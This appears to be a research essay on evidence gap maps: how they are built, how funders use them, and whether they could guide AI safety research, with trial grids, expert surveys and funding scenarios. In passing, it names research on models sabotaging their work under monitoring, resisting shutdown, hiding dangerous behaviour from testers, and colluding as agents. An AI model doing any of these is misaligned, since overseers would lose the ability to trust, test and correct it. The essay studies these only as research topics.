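The team's figures for an early version show that the collection was uneven. Of 5,914 records, 3,395 dealt with general bias and inequality in computer science and 1,582 with health. If no record was counted in both categories, fewer than 1,000 covered education, policing, welfare and all other topics. Fewer than 50 records were systematic or scoping reviews, mostly about gender or race. The team also reported significant gaps for many marginalised groups.

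Some of those gaps may come from vague descriptions. If a paper's abstract mentions only "bias", a coder will probably put it in the general category, even if the experiment compared results for disabled people. The shortage of reviews, which 3ie would call a synthesis gap, is more convincing, since there were over 100 records for each review.

The published method has no step for appraising quality between screening and coding. The filtered version would also be little help to someone who wants to know which remedies for bias are effective, because mitigating bias is one of the categories it omits.

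### A living map of health and social care

The EPPI Centre keeps another map, which covers generative AI tools in health and social care. A UK government research programme commissioned it for the Department of Health and Social Care. This map is closer to a record of what people have tested, because it includes only studies that formally evaluate how well a tool performs a particular task. The main map grew from 146 reports in the first version in 2024 to 996 in the version published in June 2026, according to EPPI Centre's *About this map* (2026).

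Shemilt, Hollands and colleagues (2024), in *Generative large language model-based tools for health and social care applications*, code each report in nine ways, including the model, the task, the area of health care and the population, but none of the nine is an outcome. A user can find studies of language models that summarise medical notes, for example, but can't filter for studies that measured harm to patients. The team provides five ready-made grids and lets users build others from any two sets of codes, but users can't build a grid of tools against outcomes.

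A separate section holds 2,104 reports that deal only with medical exams, staff training or answering patients' questions. Many of these studies are small and similar, and the team judged that they would have made the grids unreadable. It also expected them to matter less to decision-makers.

Using a language model for coding has also changed the map's categories. The team used to record the type of health service in each study, but stopped because the model couldn't classify it reliably. A subject can therefore be missing from a map because a model can't code it reliably, even if researchers have studied it.

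### The proposal for AI safety

*Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety* suggests that people working on AI safety could use gap maps to set research priorities, plan policy and allocate money. The post includes a mock-up, with invented ratings, of a map about policies that change the speed of AI progress. It has 13 policies as rows and three indicators of progress as columns. These are four of the rows:

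| Policy | Data | Algorithms | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and workforce development | High | Moderate | Low |
| Sanctions | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Military intervention | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Treaties | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings follow GRADE, a system for judging how certain researchers can be about an estimated effect. Reviewers lower a rating if, for example, the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, and raise it if the effect is very large. The post stresses that certainty is separate from the size of an effect, so "High" in the first row could mean that researchers are confident education makes almost no difference to the data available for AI.

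This design loses some of the main benefits of a gap map. All 39 cells have a rating, so a reader can't see where there are no studies. "Low" could stand for one study or for 50 contradictory ones. The ratings would also take a lot of work, because someone would have to assess all the studies in each cell together, which is close to writing 39 small systematic reviews.

The post argues that systematic reviews don't make gap maps redundant, because gap maps are quicker to make, more responsive and easier for decision-makers to interpret. People who make gap maps are less optimistic about speed. In *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making*, a guide for the Inter-American Development Bank, Acosta, Kang and Shisler (2025) warn that the maps need significant time, money and staff. Sightsavers' *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes with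 EPPI-Reviewer*, which concerns a map of research on cataracts, describes the time and cost as extensive.

Mapmakers save time on each study because they don't have to combine results, but they usually have many more records to screen. Language models could reduce that work. The equity team used them to re-screen and recode its whole collection for an update, which would have been a huge job by hand. But EPPI Centre's *Automated coding (using LLMs)* advises against using the same kind of tool in real reviews without first formally testing its accuracy. The claim about speed is plausible for a map that only counts studies, if a model does most of the coding and people check it, but doubtful for a map with a GRADE rating in every cell.

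The mock-up is easy to read because each cell contains one letter, but a real map may not be, as the full equity map shows. Acosta and colleagues recommend no more than 30 interventions or outcomes, and suggest making two maps if a team wants more.

The reader who replied to the post knew gap maps from other fields and thought they could be useful in fields where the basic ideas are settled enough for people to agree on outcomes. The reader wasn't sure what those outcomes would be for AI safety, but supported simpler maps that would show whether anyone had done a given kind of work.

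### No gap map of AI safety interventions so far

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a gap map that plots studies of AI safety interventions against measured outcomes. A search found only several related projects and ideas. A map could exist under another name, or a company or funder may have one it hasn't released.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, comes fairly close to an evidence gap map for AI safety. It sorts technical safety measures by the stage at which developers use them after training a model, and is meant to reveal gaps that could guide investment. But it classifies tools instead of sorting studies by outcome, and it leaves out alignment methods.

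Two forum posts contain similar ideas. Lloyd's *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes a database of safety interventions that would track how many people work on each. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models* asks whether anyone has matched safety organisations to the dangers they work on. Either resource would show where people are working, but not what they have tested.

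### A trial grid

We can test the reader's objection with a small grid of real research. Its rows are five safety measures. Acosta and colleagues recommend ordering outcomes along the causal chain, from immediate effects to long-term ones, so the columns run from people's views on AI risk to actual harm. Another column covers usefulness, because an AI system that refuses every request is safe but useless.

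Three pieces of research go into the grid:

- A randomised trial in Turkey, described by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that students who had used generative AI without additional safeguards performed worse once they no longer had it.
- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read material about AI safety and gave their opinions before and after. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)
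- *BLINDSPOT* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools over many steps. It includes a template for comparing responses to a risky action, such as warning the user, asking for approval or blocking the action.

| Safety measure | Concern about AI risk | Unsafe actions in a simulation | Usefulness | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in AI study tools | | | | Turkish trial |
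| Approval before an agent's risky action | | *BLINDSPOT* | *BLINDSPOT* | |
| Safety reading for AI experts | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | | | |
| Limits on collusion between AI agents | | | | |
| Protection against permanent loss of human control | | | | No event to measure |

A blank cell means only that none of these three belongs there.

#### The Turkish trial

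This study is easy to place on a map because schools already measure performance, and a mapmaker can use their measure without waiting for AI researchers to agree on a new one. The harm also happened to real students during the study. A fall in performance may not show a lasting loss of ability, but a map could list short-term and long-term results separately.

The trial also shows that the gaps in a map depend on where the team searches. It took place in schools and deals with something very similar to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no research on deskilling at the computer science conferences they examined, so a team that searched only those conferences would have left this cell empty.

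A second trial described by the Center for Global Development is harder to place on the grid. In Nairobi, an AI business coach raised profits for entrepreneurs who were already successful and lowered them for those who were struggling. Profit is easy to measure, but the grid has no row for the coach because it is an ordinary AI product, not a safety measure. Anyone designing a real map would have to decide whether to include studies that reveal a harm or only those that test a remedy. Including only tests of remedies would leave out much of the best evidence that remedies are needed.

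#### The expert survey

The survey fits its cell well, but people could disagree about what would count as success. After the reading, the experts were slightly less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the changes were too small to show that the reading had an effect. If the reading had made them more concerned, people who think the risk is high would call that an improvement, while people who think it is exaggerated would call it a harm.

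The map can include the study even if this disagreement is unresolved, but the disagreement would matter to a funder deciding whether to fund more studies in the column.

#### The agent benchmark

*BLINDSPOT* belongs in two cells because its template records both whether the harm happened and whether the agent could still do its task. For each risky moment, it compares up to eight responses, from allowing the action to passing the decision to someone else, and picks the least disruptive one that prevents the harm. Asking for approval could therefore rank above blocking the action if both prevent the harm but asking lets the agent get more done.

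A strict mapmaker might still exclude the template, since it describes how to compare safety measures but reports no findings about them. Because benchmarks are common in AI research, a map would need a rule for distinguishing studies that introduce a benchmark from those that use one to evaluate a safety measure.

The outcome is also a proxy, which researchers measure because they can't easily measure what they care about. In a simulation, approval works if the simulated person refuses the dangerous requests, but a real employee who gets 200 requests a day may approve them all without reading them. A study in the simulation column is useful evidence about the agent, but it doesn't reduce the gap in the column for harm to people.

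#### Collusion between agents

The fourth row contains no studies, although some existing research may be relevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on problems such as collusion between AI agents remains limited. It also mentions earlier research on groups of agents in conventional software and older AI, but says it is unclear whether the results apply to modern agents, many of which are based on language models.

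The older research might fill several cells in this row, which might otherwise be blank. A mapmaker could reasonably accept or reject that research, so a map should show the type of system in each study and let users filter by it.

The same difficulty arises every time developers release new models. If a team tests a warning message on one model and the developer replaces it a year later, the study stays in its cell even though the system it describes may no longer be in use. The EPPI Centre's health map partly addresses this by coding the model used in each study. But if only one of the six studies in a cell used a current model, filtering for current models will leave one study, and in another year it may leave none.

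Acosta and colleagues recommend updating a map every three to five years, depending on how fast the evidence is growing. That would be much too slow for research on AI agents. Even the health map, which had three new versions in the first half of 2026, lags by several weeks or months. Its June 2026 version included research found up to 24 April, and the map accepts only full journal articles, which often appear long after the experiment.

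#### Permanent loss of control

The last cell of the fifth row has a different problem. No AI system has permanently taken control from humanity, so nobody can observe whether a safety measure makes this less frequent. Funders normally look at an empty cell and ask whether to pay for a study, but no study could fill this one.

Researchers can still test parts of the problem, such as whether a monitoring system detects a model's attempts to sabotage its work, or whether a model resists being shut down. Those studies belong in the simulation column, and it would be a mistake to put them under harm to people just to fill that column.

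Many safety measures are also used together. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and monitor its users. Acosta and colleagues advise mapmakers to put a study of several measures in one category unless it reports their effects separately, and the transport map they describe has a category for combinations. In a map of AI safety, most studies of released products could easily end up in such a category, where they would provide little evidence about any single measure.

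### Disagreement about outcomes and lack of measurements

A gap map can have columns for several outcomes, so people don't need to agree on which is most important. Someone worried about unfair treatment and someone worried about weapons could use different parts of the same map. The reader's objection still seems partly right, because the map's makers need to agree on what each column means, and researchers need some way to measure each outcome.

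Researchers can measure some of the outcomes in the forum post's mock-up reasonably well, such as how much computing power a country has. But a policy that reduces computing power doesn't necessarily make AI safer. It could also slow safety research, or move development to a country with weaker rules. A map could show which policies researchers have studied for their effect on computing power, but users would still need a separate argument that slower progress reduces harm.

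Silva and Oduro recorded the kinds of evidence used in 2,182 safety papers from leading conferences. Their results give some idea of which columns would fill up. The paper counts below are calculated from their percentages, and a paper can use more than one kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Share of safety papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 2,050 |
| Studies of people | About 1% | 20 |
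| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 17 |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 9 |

A gap map of these papers would show many studies in the simulation column and almost none in the column for harm to people. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, and many of the dangers they had in mind have not happened, but this explains only part of the difference. Among the 77 ethics papers that name Black communities, 21% drew on participants and 19% on systems in real use, so researchers can collect this kind of evidence when they study harms that people already experience.

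Simulations also miss some problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, certain failures, such as an agent relying on out-of-date information, may appear only in real use. A cell with 100 pre-release tests might therefore contain almost no evidence about them.

A column full of studies may also contain bad measurements. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* cites research which found that many of the AI tools in an OECD catalogue used faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness. If 30 studies measured fairness with one of these faulty tools, a map that doesn't appraise study quality would show 30 studies of fairness, when it should perhaps show none. Mapmakers who can't appraise every study could at least record which measure each one used, so that users can exclude studies that relied on a bad one.

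### Where a gap map would work now

Gap maps suit harms that are already common and that researchers in other fields know how to measure, such as loss of learning, discrimination in hiring and lending, fraud, and mistakes by AI tools in health care. The outcomes could be exam results, job offers, money lost and wrong diagnoses. Measuring them doesn't require a settled theory of AI risk. The EPPI Centre's health map would be a good place to start, because its team has already found and screened the studies. Adding one code for outcomes would let users see how many studies measured harm to patients, although the team would first have to check that a language model could apply the code reliably.

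An evidence gap map covering AI agents and AI help with cyberattacks would be useful if it separated simulated results from real-world ones and gave the model and date for each study. It would go out of date quickly, so it probably makes sense only for a group that can update it several times a year.

A grid that plots interventions against final harms works poorly for permanent loss of control, extreme concentration of power or a war caused by an AI race. These would be single, very large events or slow changes in a whole society, so researchers can't compare many similar cases with and without a safety measure. A map could still follow the reader's suggestion and record which kinds of work researchers have tried, with columns for theoretical arguments, simulations and tests on real systems. If it showed 40 arguments for a safety measure and no simulations, a funder could pay for simulations.

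## How funders, assessors and regulators use the maps

To show that someone used a map, we need a named user, a decision, and some reason to think the decision would have been different without the map. It isn't enough that a funder paid for the map or that the mapmakers named a regulator as a likely reader. Several funders in international development and social policy come close to meeting this standard with their gap maps, but there is much less evidence of such use for maps of AI risk.

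### Who pays for the maps

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues say the funder had no role in designing the study, collecting the data or reporting the results. That helps keep the research independent, but it also makes the funding weak evidence that Coefficient Giving wanted the map for its own decisions.

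*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of AI safety research in early 2025 and planned to spend $40 million on them. One area was whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from people who test them. The call shows what the funder wanted to pay for, but not how it picked the 21 areas.

Governments pay for maps too. Germany's development ministry commissioned a regularly updated map of research on food and nutrition, according to 3ie's *Food System and Nutrition Evidence Gap Map*. Commissioning the map doesn't establish how the ministry used it, if it did, and finding that out would require a separate record.

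### Decisions that followed gap maps

*The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) is the fullest account of how such maps are used. It covers nine maps, and White credits four of them with informing decisions about which new studies to fund. The table gives six of his examples.

| User | Subject of the map | Decision | Evidence that the map affected it |
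|---|---|---|---|
| IMMANA, a research programme | Methods for studying how farming affects nutrition | Which research proposals to fund | Applicants had to justify their studies by reference to the map |
| Porticus, a foundation | Abuse of children in institutions | To evaluate an established programme in African countries | All the existing studies of the programme came from the United States |
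| Centre for Homelessness Impact | Homelessness | To commission three systematic reviews | Only 21 of 264 studies in the first map were reviews |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Preventing violence among children | To commission three systematic reviews, with 10 to 12 more planned | Staff work on the map and its summaries helped to identify the topics |
| NICE, which writes guidance for health care in England | Homelessness | What to include in guidance on care for homeless people | NICE used the map and the reviews based on it |
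| UK Department for International Development | Disability in poorer countries | To commission three rapid reviews | The reviews used the studies in the map |

The most direct evidence comes from IMMANA, which built the map into its application process. *Ag-nutrition funding opportunity*, a notice by the programme's communications manager, Sylvia Levy, offered up to eight grants of up to £250,000 each and described the map as an important resource for applicants. In a call reposted by NGOBOX, IMMANA expressed particular interest in proposals guided by the map's findings. White goes further, saying that applicants had to refer to the map. Any of these arrangements would push researchers towards the gaps it identifies, but this evidence doesn't show which proposals won funding because of it.

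Porticus worked with the consultancy Giving Evidence to compare its child protection grants with the map. Some grants, mainly for education, were in areas with some research, while others, mainly for safeguarding, were in areas with very little. Most of the studies came from rich countries, but Porticus works mainly in middle-income and poorer ones, so a cell with several studies could still be a gap for Porticus. *Advancing interactive evidence maps* describes a similar idea, a map of drug and alcohol programmes that shows the available services next to the research on them.

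3ie is the development funder that created the standard gap map. Snilstveit and colleagues describe how it funds several evaluations at once on a single theme, such as immunisation or humanitarian aid, and uses its own maps to decide what they should cover. The people who find gaps at 3ie therefore work alongside people who can fund studies to fill them. The MIT repository has no such arrangement with a funder.

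Most of these users also needed more than a map. White points out that a map leads people to research papers, which many decision-makers have no time to read. Porticus paid for a guidebook explaining what the studies found, and the homelessness centre used its maps to build a website that compares interventions. A minister using the MIT repository would face a similar problem, because each entry leads to a long framework rather than advice on what to do.

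### How far to trust these examples

White headed the Campbell Collaboration when he wrote his account, and he thanks several of the organisations involved for information. He looked for examples of use, not for maps that people had ignored. His summary table lists the Mastercard Foundation as a user, but he writes in the text only that the foundation *will* use its map.

Every organisation in White's examples planned to use the map before commissioning it. White recommends this, and *Research—What is it good for?* (White and Welch, 2022) calls it the main way Campbell gets its reviews used. Planning ahead is sensible, but it makes a map's effect harder to judge. The Department for International Development was about to host a summit on disability and launch two funds for work on it, so it would probably have paid for some disability research anyway. The map more plausibly affected the details.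 The charity Sightsavers, for example, used the gaps to shape its own programmes and evaluations.

Writers can also report a suggested use of maps as an actual one. *The Global Evidence Mapping Initiative*, a paper about a set of health maps, suggests that funders *can* use maps in "evaluating the need for further funded research when reviewing a grant application". Saran and White later used the same words in a list of what funders *do* with maps. They may have known of real cases, but the matching wording suggests they borrowed the idea.

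3ie has tallied the times people used research it funded. In a presentation on 3ie's work, Gaarder gives results from this tally for 2013 to March 2020, including decisions to change programmes or close ones that didn't work. The tally combines maps with evaluations, reviews and working papers, so it can't show how often people used the maps. The FCDO Research Commissioning Centre, which 3ie helps to run, says in *Walking the talk on evidence use in policymaking* that the influence of research is difficult to track.

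A stronger test would be to give a map to some grant panels but not to others and compare what the two groups funded. Without such a test, the examples are fairly good evidence that funders consult maps they have asked for, but weak evidence that the maps improve their grants.

### Asking experts where to spend

Funders can also ask experts directly which research they should pay for. O'Brien and colleagues, several of them at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), did this from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one of 105 areas of technical research. The raters gave each area two scores from 1 to 5:

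- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses.
- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These are five of the areas, with the number of raters in brackets:

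| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Measuring and testing multi-agent systems | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

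Only three people rated the top area. If one of them had given it 4 for importance instead of 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have ranked third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Raters also chose fields according to their expertise, so many probably scored their own kind of work.

The survey has an advantage over a count of papers because it asks what extra money would achieve, but the answer depends on the amount. Controlling access to models scored very high on importance but low on tractability, perhaps only because $10 million is too little. Similarly, in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a ranking by the AI security company Irregular, the most important priorities tend to need governments or large institutions, while the most cost-effective ones are basic shared resources and procedures. A funder with $200 million might reasonably choose from a different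 part of either list.

The survey ranked three areas of multi-agent research highly, at seventh, eighth and eleventh. This supports more funding for the subject, but the survey is not fully independent of the MIT repository, because O'Brien and colleagues took much of their list from Anwar and colleagues (2024), one of the five documents in the repository that mention multi-agent risks. They also left out policy and social research, so the low profile of those subjects in the survey is not evidence that they are low priorities.

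Another option is to ask experts to agree on a set of topics without scoring them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) groups research priorities by policy area and has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Such a document can alert a funder to subjects that few people have published on, but the funder still has to choose among them.

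So far, the clearest users of the IAPS survey are people asking for funding. IAPS cited the survey when it offered to recommend goals for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, argues for federal research partly on the basis of recent findings of expert consensus. Neither example shows that a funder changed a grant.

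### From an apparent gap to a grant

Suppose a foundation has $2 million to spend over two years and reads that only 7% of the repository's documents mention multi-agent risks. That figure is weak evidence of a gap, and the low counts of papers from companies and conferences are better evidence. But "multi-agent risks" is too broad to fund, so the foundation narrows the topic to whether AI agents that buy and sell supplies for different companies will learn to keep prices high, and whether the operator of an online marketplace could prevent it.

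The foundation can check whether this gap is real without commissioning a full map. Snilstveit and colleagues describe a quicker product, an "evidence inventory", which lists the studies on a narrow subject from one to four databases. It takes five to ten days, compared with the three to six months they allow for a gap map. The search should include economics journals and older research on trading software, which a search of AI conferences would miss. If it found plenty of simulations in which agents collude but almost no tests of ways to stop them, the foundation would have no reason to pay for another demonstration of the problem.

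Expert ratings don't help much in deciding whether the risk matters enough. The panel in Saeri and colleagues' study gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with cost-effective safeguards, so this threshold would not rule out any of them. An estimate of the specific harm is more useful. If hospitals buy $500 million of supplies a year through these agents, and collusion raises prices by 2%, the hospitals pay an extra $10 million a year. If they buy only $5 million this way, the extra cost is $100,000, and the foundation should probably look elsewhere unless it expects the agents to spread quickly.

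Research could reduce the harm only if somebody acted on the results. The survey's tractability scores for multi-agent research are encouraging, but they are for $10 million of funding, five times the foundation's budget, and for much broader subjects. The foundation therefore asks marketplace operators whether they would hide each agent's offers from the others if a trial showed that this lowered prices. If none of them would, and no competition authority would require it, even a good study might have no effect.

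The foundation also has to find out who already funds this work. Published papers aren't enough to show this, because a grant may not lead to a paper for two years. The foundation could ask the funders that O'Brien and colleagues name in connection with similar research, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as the Cooperative AI Foundation. It should also ask companies. Delaney and colleagues expected in 2024 that companies would make slow progress on multi-agent safety without outside money, but a company that now sells purchasing agents has legal reasons to check whether those agents collude.

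Suppose another funder is already paying for more simulations, but nobody is funding a trial with real buyers. The foundation offers $1.2 million for the trial. Half of the purchases, chosen at random, will follow the usual rules and half will be made with the offers hidden, and the researchers must publish the results whatever they find. The foundation looked into the subject because of the 7% figure, but none of its reasons for making the grant depend on that figure.

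### Assessors, regulators and companies

Slattery and colleagues suggest many uses for the repository. Developers could check designs against its 24 subdomains, auditors could organise their work around its seven domains, and regulators could use its entries to make vague references to "harm" more specific. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* adds that it could help people develop courses and policies. But the paper presents these uses as advice and does not name a regulator, auditor or company that has followed it. Some may have done so without outsiders knowing, since companies seldom publish their internal lists of risks.

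Researchers and database editors have clearly used the taxonomies to sort material. The AI Incident Database has sorted incidents by the repository's domains, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* builds on the 2025 mitigation taxonomy. Members of the repository's own team produced most of the other large examples, including the expert study and the study of company disclosures. Sorting material is different from deciding whether a company may release an AI system.

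The repository took entries from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report. It would be harder to establish that the repository influenced the report. Independent experts had full discretion over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even if they relied on an outside taxonomy, that would not mean any government had adopted it.

Regulators and assessors often start from rules they already have. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* helps departments apply the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on managing risk, to AI. An outside list could help staff identify risks, but they would still have to assess and deal with each one. Prandi and colleagues also started from existing rules, sorting test questions by the categories in the European Union's code of practice.

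The EU's AI Act defines high-risk AI systems largely by what people use them for, such as hiring staff or controlling borders. A hiring tool falls under those rules because of its purpose, regardless of how many of the repository's risks apply to it. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository's 1,725 examples give practical meaning to terms such as "high-risk AI systems". The examples could help an employer think about what might go wrong with a hiring tool, but not work out its legal duties.

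The evidence of adoption would be better if a company's risk register cited a subdomain and there were a record that staff added a test or delayed a release because of it.

### A long checklist as proof of diligence

Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist and say that organisations can show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A checklist can remind people of risks they would otherwise forget. But a company could misuse it by writing one sentence beside each subdomain and presenting the completed form as evidence that its product is safe.

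Two hypothetical hospitals buy an AI tool for writing up medical appointments. The first fills in all 24 rows of a risk checklist. Beside "lack of capability or robustness" it writes that the supplier tests for accuracy, and it gives equal space to competition between AI developers, which it can barely influence. The second has no checklist, but its doctors compare 500 of the tool's notes with recordings of the appointments and find that 15 contain the wrong dose of a drug. An auditor who counted completed rows would prefer the first hospital, but the second knows far more about the main danger to its patients.

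The phrase "each relevant subdomain" also lets the company decide what is relevant. A chatbot company could mark overreliance as irrelevant because its terms of service tell people not to depend on the product. Some risks will not be on any general list, and Slattery and colleagues advise people in narrow fields such as medical diagnostics to consider a more specialised taxonomy.

An assessor could avoid most of these problems by asking for evidence on a few serious risks instead of a comment on every risk. For each one, the company would state what it tested, what it found and what result would have made it change the product. The general checklist would still help the company and the assessor choose those risks at the start.

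### Frequent mention as a priority

Although the repository does not measure likelihood or severity, some of Slattery and colleagues' suggestions use its counts to guide policy. For example, they propose that regulators could use training requirements for the share of risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for the share attributed to AI systems. But those shares depend on how documents word their risks, and rewording a sentence about data leaks could change how the risk is classified without changing the best remedy.

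A regulator that allocated resources by these counts could waste a lot of money. Suppose it assigns 100 inspectors in proportion to the repository's entries, so that 14 of them work on discrimination and toxicity. If the repository then added a framework that divides toxic content into 100 detailed types, that domain's share of entries would rise from 14% to about 19%. The regulator would move five inspectors to it from other work, even though nobody had suffered more harm.

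A risk can be mentioned often without being under control. Slattery and colleagues say their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where people understand the risks and can manage them, but the repository doesn't record how well anyone can manage a risk. Its documents mention unfair discrimination more than any other subdomain, yet a company that builds a hiring tool may still have great difficulty preventing it.

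Counts of studies are more informative when compared with something outside the literature, such as the amount of money at stake. Gaarder compared each sector's share of international aid with its share of impact evaluations. Transport received 10.5% of the aid and had 0.8% of the evaluations, while health received 7.1% and had 25.3%. This suggests donors spend a lot on transport without knowing much about its effects. This gap alone doesn't justify moving evaluation money from health to transport, because it is much harder to find a fair comparison for a motorway than for a vaccine.
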